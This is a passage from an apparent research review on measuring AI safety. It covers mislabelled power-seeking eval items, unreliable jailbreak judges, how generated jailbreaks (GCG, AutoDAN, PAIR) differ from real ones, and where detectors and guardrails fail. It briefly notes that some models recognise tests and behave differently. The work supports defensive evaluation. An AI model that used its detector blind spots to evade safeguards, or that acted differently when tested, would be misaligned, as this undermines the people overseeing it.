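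*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), a post from a research training programme, re-examined the dataset and found serious errors that the spot checks had missed. Some model-written items had a hint such as "CORRECT" beside one of the answers, others contained no question, and a few appeared more than ten times. In two categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the entire answer key was inverted.

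An inverted answer key can reverse a conclusion about safety. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* reports that Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. If the 88% was scored with the inverted key, the correct figure is 12%, and most of the gap comes from a labelling error. But inverted keys can't explain all of the difference across the dataset. Averaged over all 16 categories, Haiku's answers to the two kinds of question differed by 23 percentage points, and two inverted keys could account for at most 12.5 of those. The two sets of questions also covered different topics. New questions from a more recent model reduced the gap to 2 or 3 points, but only after the researchers steered that model towards the topics of the human-written questions.

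Human-written questions can't be assumed correct either. When a language model graded every question from 1 to 10, the model-written ones averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. But the average can be high even if the answer key is reversed for a whole category.

*ATBench* (2026) is a safety test made up of generated records of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. After automatic filtering, five reviewers from the team that built it read every record. They changed the safe or unsafe label on only five records, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of failure, on 129 of the unsafe records. Outside reviewers might have changed more labels.

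When there are too many items for people to read, software can flag the suspicious ones. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, uses a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, had much less success with a simpler rule, which flagged a question when at least half of the models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. An automated check of about 1,000 flagged questions found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. So when most models disagree with the key, a person should check the question before anyone changes the key.

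### How wrong labels change a score

Take a test with two possible answers, and let e be the share of items that a model truly gets wrong and v the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose the label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. The test counts a failure in two cases: the model is wrong and the label is right, or the model is right and the label is wrong. (If both are wrong, they agree, and the test counts a success.) So

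$$\text{observed failure} = e(1-v) + (1-e)v = v + e(1-2v)$$

If v is 22%, which lies between the error rates in the digit and text studies, a model that truly fails on 5% of items appears to fail on 0.05 × 0.78 + 0.95 × 0.22 = 24.8%. A model that truly fails on 10% appears to fail on 0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.22 = 27.6%. The second model fails twice as often as the first, but on the test both look similar and rather poor. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.8 because the formula multiplies every gap by 1 − 2v, which is 0.56 here.

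A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. If each model is tested on its own random set of items, researchers need about nine times as many items to detect the difference as they would with clean labels. If both models answer the same items, they need a little over three times as many. A large generated test can easily supply those items, and it will rank the two models correctly as long as the label errors are independent of the models and v is below 50%. But adding items won't fix the measured failure rates, which will still be far too high. Researchers who know v can recover the true rate by solving the formula for e, but finding v requires people to check labels.

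### Errors that favour one model

Label errors often depend on the model being attacked when researchers build a separate set of attacks against each one. An attack can fool a weak model with a clear image, but it may have to change what the image shows to fool a robust one. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) had people label attacks on digit classifiers with and without the paper's defence. The attacks on the undefended classifier left the true label unchanged, but those that made the defended classifier confidently wrong changed it. These attacks came from a search on each image, not a learned generator, but a generator trained against a robust model may also have to change what the image shows.

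Suppose a weak model truly fails on 10% of its attacks and 5% of their labels are wrong, while a robust model fails on 5% of its attacks and 15% of their labels are wrong. By the formula, the weak model appears to fail on 14% and the robust model on 18.5%, which reverses their ranking. More data would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Shared mistakes can also reverse a ranking when every model answers the same questions. Suppose the generator mislabels 22% of items, and a model trained on similar text fails on 10% of items, all of them among those 22%. If its wrong answers match the wrong labels, it gets credit for them and is marked wrong only on the remaining mislabeled items, so its observed failure rate is 12%. An unrelated model with a true failure rate of 5% would have an observed failure rate of 24.8%. Unusually close agreement with wrong labels is therefore suspicious in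 itself, and Land uses it to look for models that may have seen a test's answers in training.

### Judges of attack success

For attacks on language models, the doubtful label is often the judge's verdict on the reply, and mistakes in these verdicts distort the attack success rate. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that the automatic judges then in use overstated success compared with people. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it may comply with a request without giving a useful answer. Their judge, StrongREJECT, scores how much useful information a reply gives, and it agreed with people better than earlier judges did.

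StrongREJECT did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, used StrongREJECT to flag harmful replies, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged ones. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped, since the paper also reports that replies become rarer as the harm rating rises.) Strict labeling can't explain the difference, because people counted even partial compliance as harmful, whether or not the information was correct.

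The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half harmful and half harmless, and most did little better than guessing. Their error rates would probably be lower on replies in general, because the test included only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out most easy cases, such as plain refusals. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed as safe, so the number of harmful replies it missed is unknown.

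*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found a milder problem, also in a sample chosen to include many disagreements between judges. Two raters from the research team labelled 240 replies and found 108 of them ambiguous or only partly compliant, so some apparent judge errors reflect real uncertainty about what counts as harmful. On the 132 clear replies, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times, Llama Guard 102 times and the HarmBench judge 88 times.

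The errors also depend on the model and the attack, so they distort comparisons. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench judge correctly labelled 45% of one model's replies to undisguised requests and 58% of another's. The study also included Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would flag about ten in a full run of 10,000, and one flagged reply is enough for the attack to count as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had found harmful.

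Adding more judges doesn't solve this. For some kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Correcting a judge with a sample of human labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine many cheap machine labels with a few human ones. It makes no assumption about how good the machine is. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimated failure rate is

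$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here p̂ is the failure rate that the judge finds on a large sample. People also label m further replies, chosen at random. For each of these, Ŷ is the judge's label and Y is the human one, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The sum measures the judge's average error, which the formula subtracts from p̂.

Suppose a judge finds failures in 12% of a large sample of real conversations. In a subsample that people also checked, the judge finds failures in 13% and people find them in 18%, so the judge's figure is 5 points too low. Adding those 5 points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%.

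The 18% is based on few replies, and using the large sample as well can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge labelled 10,000 replies, people labelled 500, and the two disagreed on 9% of those 500. The 95% margin of error is then about 2.7 points for the corrected estimate and 3.4 points for the human labels alone. People would have to label about 800 replies to get the same precision without the judge.

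This advantage disappears if the judge is poor. In the same example, the human labels alone give a more precise answer once the judge disagrees with people on more than about one reply in seven. A refinement called PPI++ addresses this by giving the judge's labels less weight the less they add. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can still do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them, and its software requires at least 15 human labels. In the paper's simulations, leaving the judge's scores uncorrected produced false positives, in which tests reported differences that did not exist.

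An older correction works by solving the label-noise formula. If the judge catches a share q₁ of real failures and correctly passes a share q₀ of harmless replies, then the rate it reports is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

which is the earlier formula when q₁ and q₀ both equal 1 − v. Solving for θ means dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1. For a judge close to guessing, that number is close to zero, and small errors in estimating q₀ and q₁ become huge errors in the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method in large samples.

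The human-checked replies must be a random sample of the same population as the rest. Labeling only the replies that a judge flagged, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, isn't enough because it gives no information about the failures the judge missed. Judges also make different errors on different models and attacks, so a fair comparison needs a human-checked sample for each model and attack.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for labeling errors but not for the mix of inputs. If the large sample consists of generated attacks, the corrected figure is still the failure rate on generated attacks, not real ones. Model A in the earlier example failed far more often on real attacks than on generated ones, even though all the labels were correct.

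## How do generated attacks differ from real ones?

Even with correct labels, generated attacks may not resemble the attacks that people make. They tend to repeat a few patterns, often follow rules that real attackers ignore, and go out of date. Much of the evidence comes from detectors, models that flag hostile input. A detector that catches nearly all attacks from a familiar source can miss most attacks from another.

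### Why generated attacks differ

A learned generator produced AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets of harmful requests for testing language models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) explains in an appendix that the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to an uncensored language model and asked for ten more.

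AdvBench's 520 generated requests are repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored the similarity of every pair. About 89% of the requests had at least one counterpart with a similarity of 0.85 or more, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so AdvBench contains far fewer than 520 separate tests.

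Subject matter can't explain why 89% of AdvBench's items had near-copies. Short requests for help with crimes do resemble one another more than mathematics problems do, but HarmBench, a similar set of harmful requests, had near-copies for only 16% of its items at the same threshold.

Golchin and Wetter also argue that both sets are unrealistic because the requests state their criminal purpose openly, while real attackers disguise it. They support this by counting the most common words and phrases in the two sets, but they don't compare them with a collection of real attacks. But real users do sometimes ask openly. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) had to filter plain harmful requests out of chatbot logs before they could study the disguised ones.

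Programs that turn a plain request into a jailbreak also produce repetitive attacks. When Jiang and colleagues tested several on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, one called AutoDAN found a working attack for 89.3% of requests. The researchers also gave each program 30 tries per request and averaged its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five different working attacks. AutoDAN scored 19.4% on this measure because it couldn't find a second attack. On the same two measures, PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite requests, scored 94.3% and 59.5%. The team's own program, which gives a language model tactics taken from real users, scored 93.1% and 88.1%. The team designed the second measure along with its program, but the result suggests that real examples can make a generator less repetitive.

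Generated and real attacks also differ in threat model. GCG, an attack introduced in the same paper as AdvBench, uses a model's gradients to search for text that gets past its safeguards. This text looks nothing like ordinary writing. Jiang and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well, at about 4,063. Text from the other three programs scored between 8 and 14.

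*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) excludes generated attacks from its dataset on the grounds that they are rare, costly and hard for most attackers to make. It also excludes attacks spread over several messages, which real attackers can use. Its detector, trained on human-written jailbreaks, caught more than 99% of other human-written ones, but only 12% of 1,200 prompts made with GCG and 9% of 1,600 made with AutoDAN. Those prompts were made by combining only 24 GCG texts and 32 AutoDAN texts with 50 harmful requests, so the sample for each attack was small. GCG and AutoDAN are also search programs, and a learned generator that imitates human writing might produce attacks more like real ones.

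### Attacks collected from real users

Jiang and colleagues studied real attacks in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They kept the 16,854 prompts that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. The researchers read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 label the full set and propose further tactics. GPT-4 labelled 105,438 uses of a tactic, which the researchers clustered into 5,688 groups.

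They analysed jailbreaks from automatic methods in the same way:

| Source | Prompts | Distinct groups of tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.68 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 3.93 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that users' prompts contain the greatest variety of tactics. The number of groups can't establish this, because the sample of users' prompts was about 40 times larger than any of the others. PAIR produced slightly more groups per prompt (0.41 against 0.34), but this comparison favours small samples, since new groups become rarer as a sample grows. A fairer test would count the groups in a random sample of 400 of the users' prompts. The last column, which is easier to compare, shows that users combined more tactics in each prompt.

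Collections of real attacks are also biased. In one collection, a moderation filter removed any attack it didn't detect, and the next step removed attacks that didn't work on one weak model. Other collections come from forums. These show which jailbreaks people share, but not how often people use them.

Collections of real attacks can also be poorly labeled. JailbreakHub, gathered from Reddit, Discord and other sites, labels each prompt as a jailbreak or harmless. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 of the prompts labeled as jailbreaks and found only 938 that would work with any harmful request. The others included role-play written for one purpose and some harmless prompts.

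Real attacks are also much rarer than in most test sets. In about 19,700 WildChat prompts, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.3%. They read only the prompts that had received a harmful reply, so they may have missed some jailbreaks. At a rate of 0.3%, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would raise more than three false alarms for every jailbreak.

### How attacks change over time

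Real attacks keep changing, so a detector or generator built on last year's attacks may not suit this year's. Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the next nine without retraining it. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

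Retraining every week prevented most of this decline. Over the whole period, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and a retrained one caught 99.7%. The retrained detector did equally well whether people labelled the new prompts or it used its own predictions as labels. But its own predictions worked less well when it started with only one week of human labels. Even with a looser limit of 0.3% on false alarms, it then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when people kept labelling.

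The paper describes its data as real user interactions, but the researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks. They started from 76 jailbreaks on a website where visitors voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring those with many or fast-growing votes, and attached a harmful question from another dataset to each. They introduced each jailbreak on the day its votes peaked, which may have been well after people began using it.

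Each of the 76 jailbreaks therefore appears about 40 times on average. A detector retrained every week has usually seen the same wording before, which may partly explain why its own labels were good enough. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. Attackers trying to evade it would probably change their methods faster.

### Two ways to measure the mismatch

One way to compare generated attacks with real ones is to train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is right with probability a on new examples from an even mix of the two, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1. In the opening example, 80% of generated attacks and 20% of real ones were type 1. The best classifier guesses "generated" for type 1 and "real" for type 2, and it is right 80% of the time. This gives a lower bound of 0.6, which equals the true distance.

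Separating attacks by source is often easy. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using features computed from a language model's internal activity. It was right 96.6% of the time.

A classifier's high accuracy at telling generated attacks from real ones shows that the two collections differ, but not that the difference matters. If every generated attack ended with a full stop and no real attack did, a classifier could separate them perfectly, even though the target might fail on both equally often. But some models recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, so a superficial difference can matter. Low accuracy doesn't guarantee that the collections are similar, because the classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

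A text-similarity score is another option. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced one for comparing generated text with human text. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts texts from both collections into shared groups. Let P be the share of human texts in each group and Q the share of generated texts. MAUVE compares both with a blend of the two,

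$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$$

using a pair of Kullback–Leibler divergences, KL(Q|R_λ) and KL(P|R_λ). A divergence is large when its first distribution puts weight where the second puts little. KL(Q|R_λ) therefore grows when the generator writes things that people rarely write, and KL(P|R_λ) grows when people write things that the generator rarely produces. Comparing P with Q directly would give an infinite value if the generator never produced some group, which is why MAUVE uses the blend.

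Varying λ between 0 and 1 traces a curve showing the trade-off between these errors. Each divergence D is plotted as exp(−cD), where c is a fixed scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve, and it equals 1 only when P and Q are identical.

The full curve shows which kind of error a generator makes, but the MAUVE score, which reduces the curve to the area under it, does not. Suppose a fifth of one generator's output is attacks that nobody makes, while another generator never produces a fifth of the attacks that people do make. If both are otherwise perfect, they get the same score, because swapping the real and generated distributions leaves the area unchanged. For testing, the missing attacks are much worse. Researchers can discard the useless attacks, but their tests won't reveal a model's failures on the missing ones.

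MAUVE also ignores differences within a group, and two prompts can be similar in topic and style even if only one breaks the target. Pillutla and colleagues tested the score on web text, news and stories, not on attacks, and a high score doesn't predict that generated text will be useful for training. MAUVE and the classifier both need a sample of real attacks, and neither can reveal a type of attack missing from that sample.

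### Testing on a dataset left out of training

When datasets are easy to tell apart, the usual practice of testing a detector on held-out examples from the same datasets it trained on can make it look better than it is. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out, counting two closely related datasets as one. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious.

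Fomin reports AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A simple detector that reads the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. It therefore put 8.8% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%. With three other language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

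The results vary widely between datasets, which the overall figure doesn't show. On six datasets with official test sets, the detector's accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when it had not trained on the dataset being tested. When a dataset of attacks on AI agents was left out of training, the Llama-based detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in it, while a detector based on a small Qwen model caught none.

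Part of the reason may be that eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A detector can do well on these by learning to recognise the dataset, without learning what makes a prompt malicious. But the gap was still 12.5 points on a group of datasets that contained both, so this can't be the whole explanation. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none raised accuracy on left-out datasets by more than 0.7 points.

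The measured detection rate therefore depends heavily on the test set. When Fomin left AdvBench out of the training data, the detector still caught 90.8% of AdvBench's requests, but when he left out HarmBench, it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench's. A developer who tested on AdvBench alone would have expected the detector to catch more than twice as many of HarmBench's requests as it did.

These results measure differences between datasets, not specifically between generated and real attacks. The collection includes both machine-written and human-written prompts, and a new real attack may be easier or harder to detect than any of them. Fomin warns that testing on a left-out dataset doesn't measure how well a detector handles attackers who adapt to it. A more direct test would be to train a detector on all the generated datasets and test it on attacks collected from users.

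*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails, which are models that decide whether to block a prompt. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on 145 unseen ones.

Young created the unseen prompts for the study instead of collecting them from real attackers, and acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles that seemed likely to succeed. The public prompts were closer to real attacks, since they included 500 jailbreaks collected online in 2022 and 2023. Some labels are also debatable. One printed example of a new attack asks how to protect against deception, which a guardrail could reasonably allow.

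The two sets also differed in their share of harmless prompts, which by Young's totals made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that blocks too little will score better on the public set for this reason alone. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 51.1% on the public set to 24.8% on the new one. Judging by the published figures, though, it blocked about 22% of the public attacks and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its detection of attacks hardly changed.

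Qwen3Guard blocked about 90% of the public attacks and at most 36% of the new ones, so the mix doesn't explain its decline. The margin of error on the new prompts, about eight percentage points, is also far too small to explain it. Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts, or the model may be weak against the styles that Young chose. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

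### Deepfakes

Real attacks may also come from learned generators and still differ from generated attacks made in a laboratory. Deepfakes are images, audio or video made or altered with AI, often to deceive. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects real and fake items that were circulating in 2024. Most came from TrueMedia.org, a free service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit suspicious material. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images.

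Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI, and excluded any they couldn't decide on. When the team leader rechecked a random tenth, the labels disagreed for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images. Most of these disagreements were over whether an item was clear enough to label, and at most 2.1% were between real and fake. The audio labels are less independent than the others because the team used commercial detectors to help settle some hard cases.

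Open-source detectors that had scored close to a perfect AUC on earlier datasets did little better than guessing on the new collection. Their AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, and none scored above 0.58 without further training. Commercial detectors and open-source ones trained on part of the collection did better.

Many of the laboratory sets used older generation methods. They often applied a few kinds of alteration to carefully chosen videos, changed only faces, or included speech only in English. The new collection has material in 52 languages from 88 websites. Its deepfakes may also be harder to detect than typical ones online, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. The results therefore probably overstate how often detectors fail on all circulating deepfakes, though people most need detectors for these difficult cases.

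### Reweighting generated attacks

If generated attacks include every real type but in the wrong proportions, importance weighting can correct the failure rate. Each generated attack x gets a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where P(x) is how often the attack occurs in reality and Q(x) is how often the generator produces it. The real failure rate is then the average of w(x) over generated attacks, counting zero whenever the model withstands the attack:

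$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f \text{ fails on } x\}\big]$$

In the opening example, type 1 has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and type 2 a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With 1,000 generated attacks, the calculation is:

| | Failures on 800 type 1 attacks | Failures on 200 type 2 attacks | Weighted failures | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 40 × 0.25 + 60 × 4 = 250 | 25% |
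| Model B | 120 | 30 | 120 × 0.25 + 30 × 4 = 150 | 15% |

The corrected rates match the true ones, but the correction reduces precision because the rates then depend mostly on only 200 attacks. Model A's corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a test on 1,000 real attacks.

Attacks are not usually sorted into types with known shares, but the weights can still come from a classifier trained to separate real attacks from generated ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives probability c(x) that attack x is real, the weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). For type 2 in the example, c(x) is 0.8, so the weight is again 4.

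This works only if the real and generated attacks overlap and the classifier's probabilities are accurate. When a classifier can separate them almost perfectly, nearly all generated attacks get weights close to zero, and a few that look real get very large ones. An attack with c = 0.999 has a weight of 999. The estimate then depends on a handful of examples, even if the classifier is telling the two apart only by punctuation.

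Fomin also tried reweighting as a remedy, but to train detectors, not to correct a failure rate. It did not close the gap on left-out datasets. The weights could not match the mix in the left-out dataset because the detector was not trained on any of that dataset.

Weighting cannot correct for a type of attack that the generator never produces. Suppose the generator in the example makes only type 1 attacks. Each gets a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.2, so the weighted failure rate is 1% for model A and 3% for model B. The other 80% of real attacks are type 2, which the test leaves out, so model A's real failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 81%, and model B's from 3% to 83%.

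Rescaling the weights to average 1 doesn't help. It gives 5% for model A and 15% for model B, which are their failure rates on type 1 attacks. Both calculations rank model A as better, although it fails more often on real attacks. The researcher would need some type 2 attacks from another source to find that out.

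## Does training on generated attacks protect against real ones?

Training on generated attacks can make a model more resistant to human attackers, especially if the generator has learned from human attacks. In one experiment, training on imitations of human attacks raised a classifier's accuracy on the next round of human attacks from 32.5% to 43.4%, while training on automatic word swaps lowered it to 27.9%. Anthropic has used generated jailbreaks to train classifiers that guard its language models. The classifiers have held up well against thousands of hours of human attempts, though people broke several versions.

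The experiments comparing different kinds of generated attack date from 2021 to 2023 and used models far weaker than current ones. They are better evidence about what makes a generator useful than about how much a current model would gain from training on generated attacks.

### Imitating human attackers

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses ANLI, a dataset that people built in three rounds by trying to fool classifiers. Each example pairs a short passage with a statement, and the classifier has to decide whether the passage proves the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In round 1, people wrote statements that fooled BERT-Large. In rounds 2 and 3, they attacked versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model, that had been trained on the earlier attacks. A researcher can therefore train on round 1 and test on later rounds, much as a developer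 trains on known attacks and then faces new ones.

The researchers trained two generators on the 16,946 attacks from round 1. They built both on T5, a language model about as good at the task as BERT-Large, so that any improvement could not come from using a more capable model.

- Direct imitation gives T5 a passage and the intended label, and trains it to write the statement that the human attacker wrote.
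- ICE, short for "imitation and controlled exploration", adds a small classifier that reads T5's internal activity as it writes and steers each word towards the intended label.

ICE mostly recombines phrases from its training attacks. One human attack mentioned population growth in Nassau County between 2010 and 2016, and another mentioned the Crystal Mountain Resort. ICE combined these into "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

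Sinha and colleagues then took a BERT-Large classifier already trained on ordinary examples and all the human attacks from round 1, and trained it further on generated attacks. For comparison, they also generated training data with TextFooler, BERT-Attack (another word-swapping program), and CT-GAN (a generative adversarial network for text), and with versions of their own two generators retrained on ordinary examples instead of attacks. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

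| Source of further training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE trained on ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
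| ICE trained on human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Only the generators that had learned from human attacks helped much. The same two methods did far worse when trained on ordinary examples, so the benefit came from the attacks and not just from having more generated text. Accuracy was still low. Random guessing among three answers would score 33.3%, so the original classifier did no better than guessing on the later rounds, and the best retrained one was only ten points better.

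Training on imitations did about as well on round 3 as training on more human attacks. A classifier trained on all 62,406 human attacks from the first two rounds scored 38.4% on round 3, while the classifiers trained on round 1 and imitations of it scored 40.2% and 39.9%. Sinha and colleagues give no margin of error for the 38.4%, so imitation may not really have been better, but it was much cheaper. Adding ICE's imitations of both rounds to the human attacks raised the score to 42.8%.

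Direct imitation still raised accuracy to 36.5% on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3 when the generator had only 1,024 human attacks to learn from. But the classifier had already trained on all 16,946 attacks, so this doesn't show that a developer with only 1,000 attacks would see the same benefit.

The results were weaker for hate-speech detection, where people had also attacked a classifier over several rounds. Training on imitations of the attacks from one round raised AUC on that round's test set from 0.76 to 0.84 with direct imitation and to 0.83 with ICE. On each of the next two rounds, AUC rose by only 0.02 with ICE and fell by 0.01 with direct imitation. The standard errors were about 0.02 to 0.03, so these changes could be noise. The gains of 0.08 and 0.02 in the paper's abstract come from different generators, because the abstract gives the best figure for each round.

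Training on attacks also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary examples, which is a serious drawback for a model that mostly receives ordinary inputs. On SNLI, a standard set of ordinary examples for the same task as ANLI, accuracy fell from 90% to 82% after training on human attacks, and to about 75% after further training on imitations. On a second set, MNLI, it fell from 86% to 77%, and then to 69% with direct imitation or 66% with ICE.

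Training on TextFooler's attacks hurt the classifier far more, leaving it with scores of 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI. Both are well below random guessing, so the classifier must have learned systematically wrong answers. TextFooler's poor result on human attacks may therefore reflect a failed training run as much as a difference between word swaps and human attacks.

### Letting people attack the retrained model

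People wrote the later ANLI and hate-speech attacks to fool other classifiers, and nobody attacked the classifiers that Sinha and colleagues retrained. Their results show that training on imitated attacks helps against new human attacks, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could query the retrained classifier might find weaknesses that these human attacks miss.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) had already reported a test of this kind. The task was to find the answer to a question in a passage from Wikipedia. The researchers trained a generator on ordinary questions and on questions that people had written to fool earlier models. The system then worked in four steps:

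1. Choose a passage.
2. Pick out phrases in it that could be answers.
3. Write a question for each answer.
4. Discard doubtful questions or correct their answers, partly by checking whether several question-answering models agree.

One study used a generator's output as extra training data, then asked crowdworkers to write new questions to fool the resulting models. They fooled the model trained with generated data 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the best model trained without it. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on old attacks because the crowdworkers could look for the new model's own weaknesses. However, they were paid crowdworkers, and someone with more to gain might try harder.

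Generated questions could not replace the human attacks. On questions that had fooled BERT, a model trained only on generated questions scored 44.1 on F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A model trained on ordinary human-written questions scored 43.5, and one trained on both ordinary questions and human attacks scored 65.3.

### Which generator will help?

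Researchers could avoid a lot of training if they could tell in advance which generator's attacks will help. Sinha and colleagues found that none of three common quality measures reliably predicted the results of training: the share of correct labels, the attack success rate and the similarity to real attacks.

| Generator | Correct labels | Attack success rate | Accuracy on round 2 after training |
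|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

The attack success rate here is the share of correctly labelled attacks that fooled the classifier trained on round 1. TextFooler looks better than direct imitation on both measures, and its attacks were also closer to the human attacks in round 2 according to MAUVE, a text-similarity score. But training on TextFooler's attacks did harm, while training on those from direct imitation helped.

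TextFooler changes only a few words of a human attack, so the result tends to look similar to the original even if the change has made the label wrong. Its high success rate, compared with 67% for the round 2 human attacks on the same classifier, may come from odd wording that confuses classifiers but that people rarely use.

It is more surprising that direct imitation helped, since 61% of its labels were wrong. But training can tolerate wrong labels as long as the right one is the most common. This task has three possible answers, so if the errors were split evenly between the two wrong answers, each would appear about 30% of the time and the right one 39%. Sinha and colleagues don't report how the errors were split.

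But the evidence against these measures is weak. The researchers checked only 100 labels per generator, and the 12-point difference between TextFooler and direct imitation has a margin of error of about 14 points. They also report that no measure had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy after training. But they rated only three generators for correct labels, and with three, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, so the lack of a significant correlation is almost no evidence against that measure. ICE had by far the most correct labels and did best on round 2, so correct labels may well matter when comparing generators of the same kind.

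Until there is better evidence, the safest way to choose a generator is to train a model on its output and test that model on held-out human attacks.

Researchers also have to find the right amount of data by testing. Training on 1,000 or 10,000 attacks from direct imitation left accuracy on round 2 slightly below the original 32.5%. Accuracy rose to 36.5% with 100,000 attacks and 39.1% with 850,000, then fell to 37.9% with 1.6 million.

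### Realistic and unrealistic attacks

Imitation requires a supply of human attacks. An easier option is to train on unrealistic attacks, which no real attacker could use, and hope that this also protects against real ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this for text, network traffic and malware. Its attacks came from search programs, but a learned generator can also produce unrealistic attacks.

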